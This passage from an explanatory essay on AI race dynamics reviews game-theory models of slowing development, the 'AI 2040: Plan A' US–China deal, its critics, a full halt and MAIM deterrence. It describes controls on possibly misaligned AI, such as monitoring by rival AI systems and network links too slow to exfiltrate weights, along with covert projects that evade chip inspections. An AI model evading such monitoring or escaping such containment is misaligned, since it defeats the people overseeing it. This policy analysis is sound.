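A slower pace reduces risk only if safety research makes good progress in the extra time. Each extra month adds to safety knowledge but also prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems that already exist. If safety research achieved nothing, even the common rule wouldn't slow the developers down.

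### How long a slowdown could last

Gan's companion papers examine what companies and governments could do with the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator limits the danger to roughly 1 per cent a month and promises that no advance will come more than 12 months late. Without protection, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. A developer using all its computing power for safety research would need about 17 months to reduce the danger to the limit. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

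One way to keep them is to do only safety research at first, then follow the original development schedule with every date pushed back. Computing power would keep growing during the wait, so a developer that started a year late would need only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and could use much of the rest for safety.

This is the opposite of the late pause in Plan C. Gan's main scenario favours early work because it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that what researchers learn early protects every later model. If AI makes safety research many times faster near the end, a later pause could achieve more.

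A developer may also be able to do more safety work without giving up any of its lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that takes the extra computing power from its customers instead of from capability research, mostly early in takeoff. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive during takeoff. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent when the starting risk is lower, and every capability still arrives on time. In a real race, the company would lose some income to its rivals.

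Agreements between countries may become harder to maintain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues that a country that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because its rival has less and less to learn from it. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave the other country less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, compared with 51 months of delay under the common rule.

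### Why the models disagree about promises

In both models, firms may race even though all of them would do better by slowing down together. The models differ on whether a voluntary promise can prevent this. In Gan's model, a promise to follow the common pace fails because each firm could gain by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm faces the same temptation but may resist it because its rival would respond.

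In Gan's model, developers can't respond to each other, because each chooses a research share once and keeps it for the whole takeoff. Real companies can change their plans within weeks of a rival's release, so his model probably leaves too little room for voluntary restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model may leave too much room, since it has only two firms and a threshold below which they are completely safe.

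People who agreed on the danger could still disagree about whether firms would restrain themselves. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months means an average hazard rate of about 0.92 a year, and a 25 per cent chance means about 0.19. In the earlier example, with cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.20, firms would pace at 0.92 and might either pace or race at 0.19.

For some of their figures, Fudenberg and Koh use $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. With $g$ still at 0.5, the cutoffs rise to 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.92, firms might then either pace themselves or race, and at 0.19 they would race. The more profit each advance brings, the more dangerous AI has to be before firms slow down on their own.

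## AI 2040: Plan A, a deal that keeps developers level on purpose

If companies don't slow down on their own, governments could make them. But the American and Chinese governments have the same problem as the companies, because each fears that if it slows down, the other won't. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal that might work even if neither government trusts the other.

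Kokotajlo and his colleagues offer it as a recommendation. *AI 2027* was their forecast of a race, whereas here they assume that the American government makes good decisions and that other countries behave as they realistically would. In the AI Futures Project's story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. With the deal, it arrives in 2040. (Greenblatt's Plan A is a broader category, which would include this plan.)

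### The four principles

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles. The most important is to buy time. Governments would ban companies from letting AI automate AI research as fast as possible, so progress would continue at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades.

Companies would also publish almost everything about how they train frontier models. Logs from training data centres would appear online in real time, so anyone could see how a model was designed and how its developers tried to align it. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Companies would also keep their models' weights secret, since terrorists could download a model and strip its safeguards, and a hidden project could use one to speed up its own research.

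The third principle is to let other developers catch up, so that several companies in several countries have similarly capable AI and no chief executive or president controls the only powerful system. This needs few extra rules, because others will catch up anyway if the leader goes slowly and publishes its methods.

Finally, the countries must be able to undo some of the progress if the deal fails. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, and a new race with ten or even a hundred times as many chips would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. So each side must be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal.

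### From 2029 to 2040

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes its main stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The table combines his account with Kokotajlo's.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal, declare their chips and stop training new models while they negotiate the details |
| Early 2030s | Companies resume training below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time; other countries join the deal |
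| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85 per cent a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches the best human experts in almost every profession, and governments stop it from becoming more capable |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs, and everyone receives a dividend from the government |
| 2040 | AI systems that researchers believe they have aligned take final control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

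Under Plan A, governments halt AI progress at the level of human experts because they think they can still control such systems, even misaligned ones. The systems run in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries monitors them. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades.

Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks Plan C's few months probably wouldn't be enough. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might solve the problem in a few years. If they haven't solved it by 2040, the halt can continue.

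### Finding the chips

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Under the deal, inspectors from both countries check that the factories send new chips only to licensed buyers. Existing chips are harder to find, but most are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors should be able to trace many of the others through sales records. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

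The countries then move the chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors can monitor how the other side uses its chips. The monitoring technology needs another year or two of development. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

A country that cheated could still run a secret project on the missing 1.5 per cent. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many of the project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains very uncertain.

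The answer depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Suppose a country could reach superintelligence in one year with all its chips. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a project with 1.5 per cent of those chips would need 67 years. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, it would need about eight years, three fewer than the plan takes. The project could also read everyone else's published research, though it would struggle to replace chips that wore out.

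Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could succeed quickly should be even more worried about the current race. If the hidden project needed two years, companies with nearly all the chips might need only a few months. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal could safely last until 2040.

If smugglers had brought chips into China without its government's knowledge, even an honest Chinese government couldn't prove that it had declared every chip in the country. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

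### Why a small lead stops being a problem

A close rival is much less of a threat under Plan A, because it has to stop at the same ceiling and the leader can see what it is doing. A month's lead is then worth little, so developers, unlike those in Armstrong's model, have little reason to skimp on safety to gain one.

Openness should also slow developers down, as it does in Gan's model. Live research logs would come much closer to the complete openness he assumes than today's open-weight releases do.

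Equal rivals can also check each other's safety work. A company has reasons to tell its regulator that a new training method is safe. Kokotajlo compares the company's rivals to opposing lawyers in a court case, since they know enough to find the dangers and would gain by pointing them out. These checks would work less well if all the companies wanted to use the same risky method.

The participants together need a lead over any project outside the deal, but none of them needs a lead over the others. Their shared lead has to last until they have solved alignment, which takes 11 years in the scenario. If an outside project got too close, they could raise the ceiling sooner to stay ahead, but they would lose some of the time the deal was supposed to give them.

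The United States may still need its present lead to get China to sign. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably believe waiting favors them. They would have more reason to want a deal if they decided they couldn't catch up, because a tie would be better than losing. But the closer China gets, the less it has to gain from a guaranteed tie, and its best models are already only months behind.

### If someone cheats

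Kokotajlo gives the example of a company, perhaps in China, that develops a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Its models would improve quickly, but existing alignment methods might stop working on them. Because the company's logs are public, foreign rivals and researchers would soon notice. If the Chinese regulator didn't intervene, the US government could object and then threaten tariffs. It would destroy data centres only if it feared the new method more than the economic damage.

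How much a cheat could gain depends on how long it would need to reach superintelligence. The more chips there are, the less time it would need and the faster everyone else would have to respond. Kokotajlo suggests that a dash that would take a year with the chips of 2029 might take only a month with those of 2033. Monthly audits would catch the one-year dash with at least 11 months to spare, but they might miss the one-month dash entirely. If the one-month dash were detected within a day through live logs and other governments acted within a week, they would stop it about a quarter of the way through.

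The plan includes two ways to disable or destroy the new chips. One is a kill switch that stops a chip from working unless the rival country keeps sending it a code. The other is to build new data centres where the rival can easily reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move in on the Chinese data centres, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips rather than lose them. China would do the same in Mongolia. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres near Washington.

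The threat works only if governments would carry it out. Kokotajlo's interviewer raised an objection by the AI researcher Tom Davidson that a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, so the rival might bet that the first country would do nothing. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen, for instance if an American company had a fairly convincing argument that its superintelligence would be safe. He replies that other governments would at least have had years to learn how to judge such arguments, and that they would still act if they were frightened enough.

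This reply is less convincing for the late 2030s, when more than nine in ten Americans have no paid job and live on a dividend that comes largely from permits for chips and robots. Destroying the new data centres would ruin many of these people, so the threat would be hardest to carry out when there were the most chips for a new race.

A covert project would avoid the public logs. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. The AI Futures Project gives the covert effort less than a 10 per cent chance of victory and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. One reader objected that China would benefit even if the effort failed, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit by keeping to the deal, since the plan lets its companies catch up.

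### Would either government agree?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that make Plan A attractive to China would make it unacceptable in Washington. Chinese companies would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman also thinks that putting data centres within a rival's reach would tempt countries to strike first.

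Kokotajlo agrees that the United States may be harder to convince than China, because the country in the lead is more likely to think things are going well. He and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. But he doesn't think today's politics are a good guide. The Trump administration opposed almost all AI regulation, he notes, and then suddenly ordered Claude's deployment to stop because it feared users could get round the model's safeguards. His team has also run about 100 war games, in which American and Chinese players quite often agreed to shut AI down, though usually too late.

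He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. AI companies use perhaps half their computing power for research and training. A law could limit this to 20 per cent and leave the rest for customers. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent, and Gan's square-root rule gives 37 per cent. Chinese companies would slow too, because they copy so much from American ones.

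*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the countries agree to show each other their research, but what they ban depends on who has more bargaining power. Kokotajlo's own account is fairly similar. He expects hundreds of officials from both countries to negotiate constantly, as the Americans and Soviets did during the Second World War. He worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. Even if governments adopt the plan, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

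### Better algorithms and a faster race

Controlling chips would achieve little if someone found a way to build superintelligence with very few of them. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks someone probably will, and that publishing research would make it happen sooner. The reader would let only vetted researchers see advanced findings and make it a serious crime to pass them on.

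One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if there were enough political will. In the scenario, governments already try to slow the search for new algorithms by steering companies towards larger training runs. Another reader pointed out that secrecy might not protect the deal, because if both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

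Davidson's worry about chips leads him to a different version of the plan, which restricts new data centres but lets algorithms improve. If the deal broke down, the new race would begin with few extra chips, and countries would need a long time to build more. One contributor to *AI 2040* prefers a similar version and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

Kokotajlo considers Davidson's version reasonable but prefers his own for several reasons. Governments can destroy chips, but they can't reverse the discovery of an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to be misaligned than larger numbers of familiar ones. And a safe method might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, which would be much easier to provide if companies had kept building data centres.

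These are good reasons to add chips if governments really would destroy them in a crisis. If they wouldn't, Davidson's version looks safer, because a failed deal would leave several developers level and able to reach superintelligence much faster than before. None could fall back on Plan C, which requires a lead.

### Would a complete halt be safer?

AI 2040 also describes a complete halt, called Plan S, which resembles MIRI's proposed agreement. It says a halt might even be better than Plan A but would probably not last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after a decade, the race would resume, perhaps with alignment still unsolved.

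If the open projects stopped advancing, a hidden project could also overtake them. Under Plan A, the open projects could speed up to stay ahead, though the hidden project would probably be copying much of their work.

A halt would be safer than Plan A if it held, because regulators wouldn't have to judge a series of increasingly capable systems. Kokotajlo says anyone very afraid of regulators' mistakes should choose the halt. Plan A also depends on expert-level AI being safe to build and useful for alignment research. If it isn't, there is little reason to build it early. Kokotajlo says he might switch to advocating a halt if it proved more feasible and more stable.

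### Deterrence without a deal

States might also be able to hold each other back without a deal. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state's AI project threatened the security of others, they would sabotage it, for instance with a cyberattack. The threat of sabotage should discourage any state from trying to pull far ahead.

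A state can do this without a lead, as long as it can notice a rival's rush to build superintelligence and stop it in time. That should be easier when states are close in capability, because a state far ahead might succeed before the others understood what it was doing.

MAIM would be easier to start than Plan A, since it needs no treaty or inspectors. But without public logs, states would have to rely largely on spies, who might miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. If takeoff lasted only a month, governments might have only days to decide whether to attack. An attack would also risk escalation because it would hit data centres on the rival's own territory. Plan A puts new data centres abroad to avoid this.

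Fear of a rival's power doesn't necessarily restrain states that advance together, either. If two states built misaligned AI at the same speed and neither seemed about to dominate the other, they might see no reason to attack each other.
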